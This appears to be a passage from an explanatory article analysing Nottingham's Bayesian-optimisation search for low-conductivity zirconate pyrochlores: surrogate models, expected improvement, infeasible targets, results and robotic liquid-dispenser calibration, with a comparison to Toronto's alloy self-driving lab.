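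Databases hold few crystal files for mixed pyrochlores, so the group built its graphs from the file for europium zirconate. It swapped in the right elements, calculated a new size for the repeating unit and shuffled the atoms within the A and B positions. The repeating unit has only 16 A positions and 16 B positions, so a composition that calls for 5.33 zirconium atoms has to be modelled with five or six.

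To test each model, the group left out one composition, trained the model on the other 20, used it to predict the value for the one left out, and repeated this for all 21. In the table, an R² of 1 means perfect prediction, 0 means the model did no better than always guessing the average, and a negative value means it did worse.

| Representation | Model | Mean error (W/mK) | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
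| Compositional | Gaussian process | 0.209 | −1.255 |
| Compositional | Random forest | 0.117 | 0.776 |
| Crystallographic | Random forest | 0.112 | 0.781 |
| Crystallographic, with synthetic data | Random forest | 0.061 | 0.908 |
| Crystal graph | Neural network | 0.029 | 0.970 |
| Crystal graph, with reshuffled copies | Neural network | 0.024 | 0.975 |
| Crystal graph, with synthetic data | Neural network | 0.047 | 0.872 |

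The synthetic data were nine unmeasured ceramics that an algorithm invented by interpolating between real ones and adding noise. They helped the random forest but hurt the neural network, mainly at low conductivities, because most of the invented values were around 2.2 W/mK or higher. The reshuffled copies had the same compositions but with the atoms in different places.

The crystal graph clearly did best, but an R² of 0.97 from a neural network with about 20 training examples calls for caution. The group raised the possibility of over-fitting, in which a model memorises its examples instead of learning a rule. As evidence against this, it cited a ceramic from the sparsest part of the data, between 1.8 and 1.95 W/mK. The network predicted its conductivity to within 1 per cent, while the plain random forest was off by 10 per cent. This is encouraging, but it is only one ceramic from the same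 laboratory and the same family. The tests with extra data are even weaker evidence if copies or interpolations of the missing composition stayed in the training set, because the network would then have been trained on something very close to the answer.

The random forest that used averages and the one that used element shares were almost equally accurate. Chowdhury and colleagues chose averages for the search because their optimisation software accepts a range for each input but cannot require several inputs to add up to 100 per cent. A search over element shares would therefore have proposed impossible recipes. They do not explain why they did not use the crystal graph. A likely reason is that the standard network gives a prediction without an uncertainty, and the acquisition function needs both.

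### A forest of ten trees

The surrogate model in the search is a random forest, a collection of decision trees. Each tree sorts ceramics through a series of yes-or-no questions. In a hypothetical tree, the first question might be whether the mean radius at B is below 0.70 ångströms, which would separate out most ceramics with titanium, and the next might be whether the mean mass at A is above 150. The tree's prediction for a ceramic is the average conductivity of the training ceramics that followed the same path.

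The trees differ because each one trains on a random draw from the data, with some compositions repeated and others left out. With 21 compositions, each tree trains on about 13 or 14 different ones. The forest's prediction, μ, is the average of the trees' predictions, and their standard deviation, σ, serves as the uncertainty. If all the trees agree, the prediction probably does not depend much on which compositions each tree trained on.

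Chowdhury and colleagues tried forests of between 10 and 1,000 trees and chose 10, with paths that could end in a single training ceramic. In the leave-one-out test, the first model had a mean error of 0.102 W/mK and an R² of 0.836. Ten trees may be enough for a decent average, but their standard deviation is rough and could change noticeably with a different random draw. Training a forest of 1,000 trees on 21 examples would have taken almost no computing time.

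A forest can never predict a conductivity below the lowest value in its training data, because every prediction is an average of training values. Adding more trees would not remove this limit. The forest can identify compositions that resemble the best known ceramics, but it cannot extrapolate a downward trend to conductivities lower than theirs.

### Random forests and Gaussian processes

The usual surrogate in Bayesian optimisation is a Gaussian process, which assumes that similar inputs give similar results. For a single input, a common measure of similarity is

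k(x, x′) = σ_f² exp(−(x − x′)² / 2l²)

where σ_f² sets how much the property varies overall, and l, the length scale, is roughly how far one can move before the property changes much. Close to a measured composition the uncertainty is small, and it grows with distance from the data. Wakabayashi and Otsuka (2026), in *Bayesian Optimization for Self-Driving Materials Laboratories*, describe this as the standard starting point for materials work, especially where experiments are few and expensive.

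A random forest does not account for distance from its training data in this way. Beyond the edge of the data, each tree repeats the value at the end of the nearest path. The trees may all give nearly the same value, and their agreement can be mistaken for low uncertainty where there are no data. This matters when a model trained mostly on other pyrochlores is used to search among zirconates.

Forests handle differently scaled inputs and sudden jumps better than Gaussian processes do. A Gaussian process works with distances, so Wakabayashi and Otsuka recommend putting the inputs on a common scale first. In the Nottingham search, the mean mass at A spans 34 units and the mean radius spans 0.175, so without scaling the mass would determine almost all of the distance. A tree uses one descriptor at a time, so the units don't matter. It can also fit sudden jumps, such as those at a change of crystal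 structure, which a smooth Gaussian process tends to blur.

Chowdhury and colleagues write that Gaussian processes do better in numerical spaces with few dimensions, and that random forests do better in spaces with many dimensions or some categorical inputs. Their own search has three free dimensions, all numerical, so by this reasoning a Gaussian process would have suited it.

The September comparison is inconclusive, even though the Gaussian process came last. The group fixed the model's length scale at 1, whereas the normal practice is to fit it to the data, and tested the model only on element shares. Much of the poor score came from one ceramic, samarium zirconate, for which the error was 55 per cent. In the group's statistical test, the Gaussian process's errors did not differ significantly from those of either random forest trained on the same data.

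Broader benchmarks are more favourable to forests. *Benchmarking the Performance of Bayesian Optimization across Multiple Experimental Materials Science Domains* (2021) covers five experimental datasets and recommends random forests as a capable alternative. Krokidas, Rekatsinas and colleagues (2026), in *Frugal Bayesian Optimization*, went further and argued that Gaussian processes seldom justify the computation they need, which grows with the cube of the number of measurements. With 21 measurements and a furnace cycle of 22 hours, computing time is irrelevant. The number of samples the search needs is what matters, and the rankings on that measure are mixed. Forests beat Gaussian processes on all eight artificial test functions but lost to them on five of the nine realistic problems. Each search was also allowed 1,000 samples, compared with four at Nottingham.

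A random forest was therefore a reasonable choice, but not an obviously better one. Krokidas and colleagues concluded that no surrogate is best in every case, and they describe forests' uncertainty estimates as more coarsely calibrated.

### Expected improvement

The acquisition function balances testing compositions with the lowest predictions against testing those where the model's predictions are least certain. Testing only the first kind would keep the search close to the best known ceramic, while testing only the second would yield a lot of information but might never find anything useful. The Nottingham group used expected improvement, the average amount by which a candidate should beat the best result so far, counting any failure to beat it as zero.

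Suppose that the true conductivity of a candidate follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. When lower is better, averaging over the curve gives

EI = (best − μ − ξ)Φ(z) + σφ(z), with z = (best − μ − ξ)/σ

"Best" is the lowest conductivity measured so far. Φ(z) is the area under the standard bell curve to the left of z, which is the chance of an improvement, and φ(z) is the height of the curve at z. ξ is the small margin by which a candidate must beat the best result to count as an improvement. The first term favors candidates with low predicted conductivity, and the second favors those whose predictions are uncertain.

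In an invented example, the best result so far is 1.36 W/mK and the margin is zero. The model predicts 1.40 for candidate A, with an uncertainty of 0.05, and 1.80 for candidate B, with an uncertainty of 0.40.

- **Candidate A:** z = (1.36 − 1.40) / 0.05 = −0.8, so EI = −0.04 × 0.212 + 0.05 × 0.290 = 0.006 W/mK
- **Candidate B:** z = (1.36 − 1.80) / 0.40 = −1.1, so EI = −0.44 × 0.136 + 0.40 × 0.218 = 0.027 W/mK

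Candidate B's score is more than four times candidate A's, although its predicted result is much worse. B is less likely to beat the best result so far, at 14 per cent against 21, but it could do so by a wide margin, while A can hardly improve on it by more than a few hundredths. A margin ξ of 0.05 increases the ratio between the scores because it cuts A's by almost nine-tenths and B's by only about a fifth.

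Other acquisition functions can choose differently. Probability of improvement ranks candidates only by their chance of success and would pick A. A confidence bound subtracts a multiple of the uncertainty from the prediction and picks the lowest result. With a multiple of one, the results are 1.35 for A and 1.40 for B, so it picks A. With a multiple of two, they are 1.30 and 1.00, so it picks B. Chowdhury and colleagues cite a simulation study of 554 alloys in which the functions that balanced the two aims found the best alloy in the fewest experiments.

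Expected improvement is somewhat awkward to use with a random forest. Suppose that five of the ten trees predict 1.40 for candidate B and the other five predict 2.20. The mean is 1.80 and the standard deviation 0.40, as above, but no tree predicts an improvement. B's entire score comes from the lower tail of the bell curve that the formula fits to the trees' predictions. Since a forest cannot predict below the best training value, the first term is never positive, and the search depends on the second term.

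The preprint's formula for expected improvement differs from the standard one. Chowdhury and colleagues subtract the prediction from the highest conductivity instead of the lowest, and subtract the uncertainty term instead of adding it. Taken literally, this would penalise uncertainty, which contradicts their description of the method, so it may be a writing error. But the published scores do not quite fit the standard formula either. The first target had a predicted conductivity of 2.009 W/mK and an expected improvement of 0.1216. To reach that score against a best value of 1.36, the trees' predictions would need a standard deviation of about 0.9. Even if half the trees predicted 1.36 and half predicted the discarded 2.88, the standard deviation would be only 0.76. The calculation must have used a different benchmark or formula, but the preprint does not give enough detail to tell which.

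The best zirconate in the data would be a sensible benchmark for the zirconate candidates. The current benchmark, a ceramic containing titanium, makes every candidate look poor. Changing it would give more weight to the predictions and less to the uncertainty.

### From a target to a recipe

The search returns a mean radius, a mean mass and an entropy, and nobody can weigh out a mean radius. The group therefore had a program generate random compositions with zirconium at B and at most five rare earths at A, a limit it set to keep costs down and synthesis simple. The program calculated the descriptors of each composition and its distance from the target:

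D = √( (F₁,c − F₁,t)² + (F₂,c − F₂,t)² + … )

where F₁,c is the first descriptor of the composition and F₁,t that of the target. The group then made the two nearest matches in each round. Rare-earth shares in the table are percentages, and one set adds up to 101 because of rounding.

| | Mean radius at A | Mean mass at A | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First target** | 1.105 | 149.3 | 2.43 |
| La 29, Nd 36, Gd 36 | 1.104 | 147.4 | 1.30 |
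| La 33.3, Nd 26, Gd 15, Ho 15, Yb 11.1 | 1.094 | 149.6 | 1.56 |
| **Second target** | 1.090 | 171.4 | 1.12 |
| La 43, Nd 5, Gd 5, Dy 9, Yb 38 | 1.073 | 155.3 | 1.30 |
| La 45, Nd 5, Ho 5, Dy 10, Yb 35 | 1.076 | 154.8 | 1.31 |

Chowdhury and colleagues list distances of 0.376 and 0.301 for the first two matches. Dividing each difference by its descriptor's permitted range before squaring gives 0.38 and 0.30, so they probably scaled the descriptors in something like this way. Nearly all of the distance comes from the entropy. They suggest that the limit of five rare earths was responsible, and the arithmetic supports this. Five equal shares give an entropy of 1.46 by their formula. The values they list are 0.2 to 0.3 higher than the formula gives, but no zirconate with five rare earths comes near an entropy of 2.43.

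The second target was also out of reach, in this case because the heavier rare earths are smaller, so a mixture cannot be both very heavy and fairly large. A mean mass of 171.4 requires almost pure ytterbium. Even the most favourable mixture, about 95 per cent ytterbium and 5 per cent lanthanum, has a mean radius of only 0.99 ångströms, far from the target of 1.09. The group had left yttrium out of the search because its low mass would allow impossible combinations of mass and radius, but setting separate limits on mass and radius allows such combinations for the other rare earths too. The nearest matches were about 16 mass units too light.

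The model's prediction and score are for the target composition, but the ceramic that goes into the furnace has a different composition, whose prediction and score may be quite different. The limits also had no rule to exclude compositions likely to form fluorite or a mixture of phases, and both second-round compositions turned out to contain two phases.

One remedy would be to score real recipes directly. In the carbide search that Chowdhury and colleagues cite as a precedent, the model chose from a list of 15,504 compositions, so a chemist could at least try to make every candidate. There are about 24 million five-element recipes, but a forest of ten trees could probably score them all in minutes, and the program could first remove those with unsuitable radius ratios. The laboratory would then make the best-scoring recipe.

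## What the search for better compositions has found

The Nottingham group has reported two rounds of active learning, which produced four new ceramics. The first round gave two pyrochlores that conduct heat about as well as other zirconates. The second gave two ceramics that each contain both pyrochlore and fluorite, and the group could not calculate a thermal conductivity for either. The search has not found a better insulator than the best one in its training data, which has a thermal conductivity of 1.36 W/mK. Chowdhury and colleagues write that they need more work before drawing any notable conclusions.

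### The four ceramics

| Round | Rare earths (%) | Radius ratio | Size disorder | Structure | Diffusivity (mm²/s) | Conductivity (W/mK) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | La 29, Nd 36, Gd 36 | 1.53 | 3.9% | Pyrochlore | 0.836 | 2.03 |
| 1 | La 33.3, Nd 26, Gd 15, Ho 15, Yb 11.1 | 1.52 | 5.8% | Pyrochlore | 0.729 | 1.90 |
| 2 | La 43, Nd 5, Gd 5, Dy 9, Yb 38 | 1.49 | 7.5% | Both | 0.46, 0.544, 0.655 | Not calculated |
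| 2 | La 45, Nd 5, Ho 5, Dy 10, Yb 35 | 1.49 | 7.5% | Both | 0.577, 0.594 | Not calculated |

The size disorders come from applying Wright and colleagues' formula to the published recipes. Thermal diffusivity is how quickly a temperature change spreads through a material. Multiplying it by density and heat capacity gives the thermal conductivity.

The model had predicted 2.009 W/mK for the first-round target, so it was off by 0.02 for the three-element ceramic and 0.11 for the five-element one. Chowdhury and colleagues take this as a sign that the model is accurate for completely new compositions. A much simpler guess would also have come fairly close. The three ceramics in the training data with only zirconium at the B positions measured 2.04, 2.06 and 2.14 W/mK, and their average, 2.08, would have been off by 0.05 and 0.18. The model's errors were smaller, but this comparison covers only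 two samples.

The ceramic that measured 1.36 W/mK contains titanium, so the three zirconates in the data are a fairer comparison for the new ceramics. The five-element ceramic's thermal conductivity is 7 per cent lower than that of the best zirconate. It is also lower than that of YSZ, which is about 2.3 W/mK. With the heat flow and thickness used earlier, a layer of the five-element ceramic would give a temperature drop of about 105 °C, compared with 87 °C for YSZ, if a sprayed coating behaved like a dense pellet at room temperature.

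However, the group had already made better zirconates without the algorithm. After the first round, it added measurements of 19 of its own pellets to the data. It had made these with varying proportions of lanthanum, gadolinium, yttrium and ytterbium. One with 60 per cent lanthanum and 40 per cent ytterbium had a thermal conductivity of 1.51 W/mK, and one that was two-thirds gadolinium, with equal parts lanthanum and yttrium, had a conductivity of 1.68. The search excluded yttrium, so it could not have suggested the second pellet, but the first was well within its limits.

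The second-round ceramics may also insulate well, since their diffusivities are clearly lower than those from the first round. If their heat capacity per gram is similar, scaling from the first-round pellets gives conductivities of very roughly 1.2 to 1.7 W/mK. Chowdhury and colleagues warn against crediting the low diffusivities to active learning, because the presence of two phases could explain them and the model was trained only on single-phase pyrochlores.

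The pellets were also inconsistent. Three with the same recipe ranged from 0.46 to 0.655 mm²/s, a wider gap than that between the two first-round ceramics. The group had pressed one of the three by a simpler method, but the lowest and highest values came from the other two, both made by the full method. The densities of those two differ by only about 3.5 per cent, so pores alone are unlikely to explain the gap, though cracks or a different balance of the two phases might.

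### Why more data made the model worse

After the group added the two first-round ceramics to the data, the model's mean error in the leave-one-out test rose from 0.102 to 0.136 W/mK, and its R² fell from 0.836 to 0.709. The second round could not improve the model because its ceramics had no conductivity values.

Chowdhury and colleagues noticed that the predictions had split into two clusters, around 1.6 and 2.1 W/mK. They suggest that the model associates certain features with each value, but they don't name the features. Titanium is the obvious candidate. In the measurements that Wright and colleagues published, the ten ceramics with titanium average 1.58 W/mK and the eleven without it average 2.12, leaving out the titanate that the Nottingham group discarded. The highest value with titanium is 1.90, which is below the lowest value without it, 1.97.

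A simple rule based only on whether a ceramic contains titanium therefore does surprisingly well. It divides the ceramics into those with titanium and those without, and predicts each one's value as the average of the others in its group. In the same leave-one-out test, this rule has an R² of about 0.75 on the original data and 0.73 with the two new ceramics added. The random forest did better than the rule before the first round and slightly worse afterwards. A high R² on these data is therefore weak evidence that a model can rank zirconates, none of which contains titanium.

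Some of the fall may be due to chance, because adding two ceramics changes the random draw for each of the forest's ten trees. Chowdhury and colleagues also suggest that the original score may have been too good because the model had over-fitted its small dataset.

With the 19 extra pellets, the model's R² fell well below its earlier values, and removing four ceramics with high conductivities made little difference. Zirconates now made up more than half of the data, yet the model was no more accurate for them than for the rest.

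The first round added one useful data point. *A Methodological Study on Data Representation for Machine Learning Modelling* reports that only one ceramic in the original data had a thermal conductivity between 1.8 and 1.95 W/mK. The five-element ceramic, at 1.90 W/mK, is a second, though one more point is too little to improve a model noticeably.

### Did the search favour exploration?

Chowdhury and colleagues think the first round's conductivities were unremarkable because the acquisition function probably prioritized exploring uncertain compositions over pursuing low conductivity, as the data were sparse between 1.8 and 2.0 W/mK. Whether they are right depends on which formula the software used, and the published scores don't fit the usual one.

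The formula for expected improvement printed in the Nottingham preprint differs from the standard one, which appears in *Understanding an Acquisition Function Family for Bayesian Optimization* (2023) and *Derivation of Closed Form of Expected Improvement for Gaussian Process* (2024). The preprint's version starts from the highest conductivity and subtracts the uncertainty term.

With 1.36 W/mK as the best value, the standard formula needs a standard deviation of about 0.89 to give the first target its score of 0.1216. The trees' predictions cannot vary that much, because they are averages of training values, which run from 1.36 to 2.29 once the discarded titanate is gone. For predictions that average 2.009, the largest possible standard deviation is

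σ_max = √((2.29 − 2.009) × (2.009 − 1.36)) = 0.43

Reaching even that would require every tree to predict one of the two extremes. The score would then be 0.012, a tenth of the published one.

Other combinations of formula and benchmark can be tested in the same way, with the margin for improvement set to zero.

| Formula | Benchmark (W/mK) | Standard deviation needed for 0.1216 | Possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
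| Standard | 1.36, the lowest value | 0.89 | No |
| Standard | 2.04, the lowest zirconate | 0.26 | Yes |
| Standard | 2.29, the highest value | None, as the score is always above 0.28 | No |
| As printed | 2.29, the highest value | 0.35 | Yes |

The printed formula may therefore be the one the software ran. Chowdhury and colleagues define the formula's benchmark as the highest conductivity the model predicts, which could be a little below 2.29 and would then need a smaller standard deviation. If the software did run this formula, their explanation is backwards, because subtracting uncertainty favours compositions on which the trees' predictions agree. If the software instead measured improvement from the best zirconate, the search would have balanced the two aims as usual. This is an inference from two published numbers, and checking the code, which the group says is in a public repository,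 could settle the question.

A simpler explanation, which doesn't depend on the formula, is that 2.009 is probably close to the lowest value the model could predict for any zirconate. A tree that separates ceramics with titanium from those without it puts every candidate in the search on the side where the lowest training value is 1.97. The software could therefore have produced a target of about 2.0 regardless of how much it explored or exploited.

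### A target that no mixture can meet

The second-round target combined a mean radius of 1.0898 ångströms with a mean mass of 171.4 atomic mass units. Among the rare earths that the search allowed, the heaviest mixture with that radius is about 60 per cent lanthanum and 40 per cent ytterbium:

- mean radius: 0.60 × 1.16 + 0.40 × 0.985 = 1.09
- mean mass: 0.60 × 138.9 + 0.40 × 173.0 = 152.5

The target was almost 19 units heavier than that. On a plot of mass against radius, the separate limits on mass and radius form a rectangle. Real rare earths get smaller as they get heavier, so they lie near one diagonal, and mixtures of them can reach only about a tenth of the rectangle's area. The model gives a prediction for any point in the rectangle, and the score does not penalise points that no mixture can reach.

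The first target's combination of radius and mass was only just possible. It required a mixture of about 68 per cent lanthanum and 32 per cent ytterbium, with almost nothing else. By the group's formula, that mixture has an entropy of about 0.6, but the target was 2.43. The target's entropy therefore conflicted with its radius and mass, even without the limit of five elements.

The impossible second target may also have caused the two-phase ceramics. Its radius ratio, 1.51, is in the range where both first-round ceramics formed pure pyrochlore. But to get closer to the target mass, the matching program had to add ytterbium, whose small size lowered the ratio to 1.49. The resulting recipes consist mostly of the largest and smallest rare earths allowed. These recipes fall within the range where Song and Luo had described two-phase mixtures, so two phases were foreseeable.

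Chowdhury and colleagues expected pyrochlore because both ratios are above the usual threshold of 1.46. They cite two studies in which the threshold held for high-entropy ceramics, but those ceramics had equal shares of each element. They also suspect that the very small amounts of some elements in the second-round recipes may have contributed, because an error in a small amount would matter more. They add that how a sample is made can affect its structure.

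The expected gain from the second round was very small. Its score was 0.0054, down from 0.1216, and its predicted conductivity of 2.092 W/mK was higher than both first-round measurements. If the score is an expected improvement in W/mK, it is about a tenth of the ±0.06 uncertainty on typical values in the training data. Many chemists would have changed the model or the limits before making anything else.

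For later searches, Chowdhury and colleagues propose several changes:

- exclude recipes in which any element has a share below 10 per cent
- narrow the permitted range of radius ratios
- screen out compositions that might form two phases
- drop the limit of five rare earths
- run more rounds

A narrower range of ratios looks the most useful. A minimum ratio of 1.50 would have kept both first-round recipes and rejected both second-round ones. This cut-off was chosen after the fact from four samples, but it agrees with the earlier work on mixtures. The 10 per cent rule would also have rejected the second-round recipes, though perhaps for the wrong reason. Without their minor elements, they would be mixtures of lanthanum and ytterbium with even greater size disorder, which could easily separate too.

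None of these changes deals directly with impossible combinations of mass and radius. Either scoring real recipes or adding a rule that links mass to radius would avoid them.

### How Toronto's alloy search used its failures

The University of Toronto's closed-loop search for alloys of nickel, cobalt and chromium had better results. In *Design of New NiCoCr Alloys for Additive Manufacturing through High-Throughput Experiments* (2025), Ajay Talbot and Yu Zou explain that most earlier studies had kept to equal mixtures or alloys dominated by one element, leaving much of the range of compositions unexplored.

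Their system, ALPHA-AM, started with data on 27 alloys, according to Gaulin, so it had nearly as little data as the Nottingham search. It described each alloy by 21 quantities, including thermodynamic properties and the phases present, while Nottingham used five. A laser melted metal powder to build the samples. Before comparing alloys, the team tried 90 combinations of laser power, scanning speed and powder feed rate to find settings that gave dense, stable deposits.

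The search ran for six rounds and alternated between alloys that were likely to print well and riskier ones that might turn out harder. Some builds cracked, and the team gave the model those results along with the successes. After one alloy developed hot cracks, the next choices moved back towards printable compositions. At Nottingham, by contrast, the second-round ceramics had no conductivity values, so the model learned nothing from them.

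Toronto's search ended with six printable alloys, all about 40 per cent harder at room temperature than an equal mixture of the three metals. U of T Engineering's *Self-driving lab leverages AI to develop tough new 3D-printable metal alloys* says this took a few weeks. Two of the alloys stood out in hotter tests:

| Nickel / cobalt / chromium (%) | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 12 / 62 / 26 | Hardness at 600 °C | 46.2% above the equal mixture, 4.4% above Inconel 625 |
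| 36 / 14 / 50 | Oxidation at 1,000 °C | 84.6% less weight gain than Inconel 625 |

Inconel 625 is an established nickel-based superalloy, which makes it a more demanding comparison than the equal mixture. The advantage over it is small in hardness but large in oxidation resistance, which matters because metal that oxidises in an engine gradually wastes away.

Toronto also had an easier problem. When proportions vary in steps of 5 per cent, there are only 171 recipes that use all three of its metals, compared with 3,876 that use all five rare earths in a given set. The team has so far tried the system only on these three metals, though Talbot hopes to extend it to ten or twelve elements. The team used hardness as a first screen and did not test how far the alloys stretch before breaking or how well they withstand repeated loading. An engine part would have to pass both tests. Neither Gaulin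 nor U of T Engineering describes a comparison with alloys picked at random or at regular intervals, so it is hard to tell how much of the success came from the algorithm.

Still, using failed samples would also work for ceramics. A two-phase pellet gives no usable conductivity value, but it does show that the recipe failed to form a single phase. A second model, trained on which recipes formed a single phase and which did not, could estimate the chance that a new recipe will. Multiplying that chance by the expected improvement gives a score for each recipe. A recipe with an expected improvement of 0.03 W/mK and a 30 per cent chance of forming a single phase would score 0.009, while one with 0.02 W/mK and a 90 per cent chance would score 0.018 and go into the furnace first.

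The Nottingham group already has some data for such a model. The two second-round recipes count as failures, and the two first-round recipes and the San Diego pyrochlores count as successes. Wright and colleagues also mention dropping two compositions, one because it contained extra phases and the other because it would not consolidate into a pellet. That makes only four failures, and only Nottingham's two are known to be zirconates with only zirconium on the B site. Each additional two-phase pellet would improve the estimate, and an X-ray measurement would be enough to identify one.

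## Measuring out and mixing the liquid ingredients

After the software picks a recipe, the Nottingham robots measure out the metals by dispensing liquids with a tool that the university's release calls accurate. Neither AZoRobotics nor Attwood names the liquids used to calibrate the tool or gives an error figure. Other laboratories have published error figures for their robots, and the best of these would be good enough for mixing a zirconate.

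### Why liquids suit robots better than powders

A robot can measure a liquid by moving a piston a set distance, but powders flow less predictably. Radulov, Wright and colleagues (2025), in *FLIP*, explain that cohesive powders stick to surfaces, clump and then fall in bulk, and that many powders absorb moisture, so their behaviour changes with the humidity. The team's robot shakes powder from a spoon onto a balance. After training in simulations matched to the flow of real powders, it missed its target by 2.12 mg on average, compared with 6.11 mg after training on randomly varied simulations. *SCU-Hand with Integrated Single-Sheet Valve* (2025) still calls powder handling an unsolved task in small-scale laboratory automation.

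An error of 2 mg matters most for minor ingredients. In one of Nottingham's second-round ceramics, neodymium makes up 5 per cent of the rare earths. A 2-gram batch needs about 56 mg of neodymium oxide, so a 2.1 mg error would put the amount off by almost 4 per cent. A chemist working with liquids can avoid this by diluting the solution. At 0.1 moles per litre (0.1 M), 3.3 mL of solution contains the same amount of neodymium, and a good robotic pipette can deliver that volume to within about half a per cent.

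Specialised equipment can also dose powders accurately. *Agentic LLM Reasoning in a Self-Driving Laboratory* (2026) describes an automated balance that dispenses them with a tolerance of ±0.1 per cent. The bigger advantage of liquids is in mixing. *Combining physical models with dynamically acquired experimental information* (Rendy, Fei and colleagues, 2026) describes work at the A-Lab, a self-driving laboratory in Berkeley, California, where robots weighed out powders and mixed them in ethanol with ten small zirconia balls. A robotic pipette then moved the slurry to a crucible, so even this powder route needs some liquid handling.

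Each grain in a powder mixture is a single compound, however well the powders are mixed. A grain of gadolinium oxide one micrometre across contains about 13 billion gadolinium atoms, which must spread through the solid during firing. In a 1 M solution, neighbouring metal ions are about 1.2 nanometres apart before any heating. *Machine Learning Guided Discovery of Corundum High Entropy Oxides* (2026) describes both powder and solution routes. In one powder procedure, the researchers ground the oxides for 120 hours and fired them for 24 hours at each of three temperatures. For the solution route, they stirred the liquid for 30 minutes, then heated it on a hot plate.

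### What each ingredient does

The best guide to the robots' precursor solution is the procedure the Nottingham group used by hand in 2025. Chowdhury and colleagues mixed rare-earth nitrates and zirconium acetate with deionised water and added citric acid, but they do not give the amounts.

The group used solution combustion synthesis, in which the dried ingredients react and leave an oxide behind. The nitrates supply the rare earths and help the mixture burn. *High-Entropy Oxide Nanostructures for Rapid and Sustainable Nitrophenol Reduction* (2025) explains that nitrates act as the oxidiser in this reaction, while an organic molecule acts as the fuel. Zirconium acetate supplies the zirconium, and its acetate can also burn. Deionised water dissolves the salts without adding calcium, sodium or other metals that would stay in the ceramic.

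Chowdhury and colleagues call citric acid a stabiliser that gives finer particles. It probably also keeps the metals mixed. *Rapid and Highly Efficient Synergistic Sonophotocatalytic Degradation of Methyl Orange* (2026) describes it as a chelating agent, a molecule that binds to a metal ion at several points. Without one, the less soluble salts could crystallise first as the water evaporates, which would partly undo the mixing. Citric acid also acts as a fuel. In *Ambient-pressure superconductivity in bulk single crystals of La5Ni4O10* (2026), the researchers evaporated a solution of nitrates and citric acid until it formed a gel, then raised the temperature slowly to moderate the burning.

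Citric acid needs less careful measurement than the metals because it burns away. The methyl orange study used one molecule for each metal ion, while the superconductor study used twice the mass of the intended product. For 3 grams of lanthanum–gadolinium zirconate, the first rule gives 3.8 grams of citric acid and the second about 6, a difference that would ruin the recipe if it occurred in a metal.

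### How to calibrate a dispenser

Calibration relies on a balance, because a laboratory can weigh a liquid more accurately than it can judge its volume by eye. The usual procedure is:

1. Dispense a set volume into a vessel on the balance.
2. Record the increase in mass.
3. Convert the mass to a volume using the liquid's density.
4. Repeat at several volumes and fit a line that relates the command to the volume delivered.
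5. Correct the commands and test again.

The conversion, with an allowance for evaporation, is

V = (m + e × t) / ρ

where V is the volume delivered, m the increase in mass, e the rate of evaporation, t the time between readings and ρ the density.

In *Low-Cost Autonomous Liquid Handling*, Ayeche, Sid and colleagues (2026) used this method on a 3D printer they had converted into a pipetting robot for $1,400. A motor presses the pipette's plunger, and the duration of the press sets the volume. With their first timings, the robot delivered 8 to 59 per cent too much liquid. The fitted line gives a pressing time of 0.256 seconds plus 0.098 seconds for every 100 microlitres (µL), so 500 µL takes 0.746 seconds. With this correction, the average volume was within 2 per cent of the target for targets from 200 to 1,000 µL.

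At 100 µL, allowing for evaporation changed the average from 96.8 µL (3.2 per cent too low) to 103.2 µL (3.2 per cent too high). Ayeche and colleagues acknowledge that the allowance slightly over-corrects the early readings, so the true error at this volume is uncertain.

Converting a dose's weight to volume requires the density of the liquid in use. If a salt solution is 20 per cent denser than water and the operator uses water's density, an accurate dose of 1,000 µL will look like 1,200 µL. Adjusting the robot to correct this apparent error would create a large real one. *Automated Gravimetric Calibration to Optimize the Accuracy and Precision* therefore treats each liquid separately. For each of six liquids, the researchers first looked for pipetting settings that gave consistent doses, then used the density to correct the average dose, and then checked the result.

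They were right to start with consistency, because calibration can correct the average volume but not random variation. *PANDA* (2024), a paper on a self-driving laboratory for polymer films, compares two ways of pipetting the same programmed volume. Drawing up the exact amount and expelling all of it delivered an average of 94.8 µL, with a standard deviation of 1.7 µL. Drawing up extra and discarding the remainder delivered an average of 70.6 µL, with a standard deviation of 4.0 µL. A longer stroke could raise the second average, but the doses would still vary more than with the first method.

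The table gives recent results from other laboratories, all measured after calibration. Scatter is the standard deviation as a percentage of the average.

| Dispenser | Volume | Average error | Scatter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Converted 3D printer (Ayeche and colleagues) | 0.1 mL | +3.2% | 7.9% |
| | 0.5 mL | −0.3% | 2.1% |
| | 1 mL | −1.2% | 1.1% |
| Pipette held by a robot arm (Angers and colleagues) | 1 mL | −0.49% | 0.58% |
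| | 5 mL | −0.10% | 0.16% |
| | 10 mL | −0.09% | 0.10% |
| Syringe pump (*Autonomous nanoparticle synthesis by design*) | Full stroke | 0.48% | 0.52% |

The robot arm is probably the closest comparison for Nottingham. In *RoboCulture* (2025), Angers, Darvish and colleagues tested its pipette with the weighing procedure in ISO 8655, the international standard for pipettes, and compared the robot with four experienced people. Its doses were about as consistent as theirs at 0.2 and 1 mL, and more consistent at 5 mL. Beginners do worse. In a test of ten novices mentioned in *Design and Validation of a Pressure-Driven Liquid Metering System*, many measurements fell outside the permitted limits. The syringe pumps are those in *Autonomous nanoparticle synthesis by design* (2025), which describes a portable robotic system that used them for its reagents and less precise peristaltic pumps for water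 and ethanol.

### What can still go wrong

A calibration made with water may not hold for thicker liquids. Most pipettes move a cushion of air that pulls the liquid up, and a viscous liquid lags behind the air. Velasco, Low and colleagues (2024), in *Optimization of liquid handling parameters for viscous liquid transfers with pipetting robots*, report that automated pipettes of this kind become inaccurate above 100 centipoise, about 100 times the viscosity of water. They connected a robot to an automated balance so that the robot could tune its own settings for such liquids. Nitrate solutions of around 1 M are much thinner, so viscosity should be a minor problem at Nottingham unless the robots dispense liquid that has begun to gel.

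Drips have the greatest effect on small doses. Ayeche and colleagues found that a leftover drop of 5–20 µL changes a 100 µL dose by 5–20 per cent, but a 1,000 µL dose by no more than about 2 per cent. *Pitfalls and Inherent Biases in Liquid Handling Robotics* also traces errors to droplets left on syringes. Changing the syringe and its drawing and dispensing speeds helped reduce them.

An air bubble in the pipette takes the place of liquid, and the robot may not detect it. *AEGIS* (2026) notes that the OT-2, a common low-cost pipetting robot, lacks the pressure sensors that more expensive machines use to monitor how they draw up liquid. The researchers added a camera and deliberately made incomplete doses. With its default settings, their software detected three out of five incomplete doses with red dye, three out of five with yellow, and none with water. A camera would probably have difficulty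 detecting incomplete doses at Nottingham too, because solutions of lanthanum, gadolinium and ytterbium nitrates are colourless.

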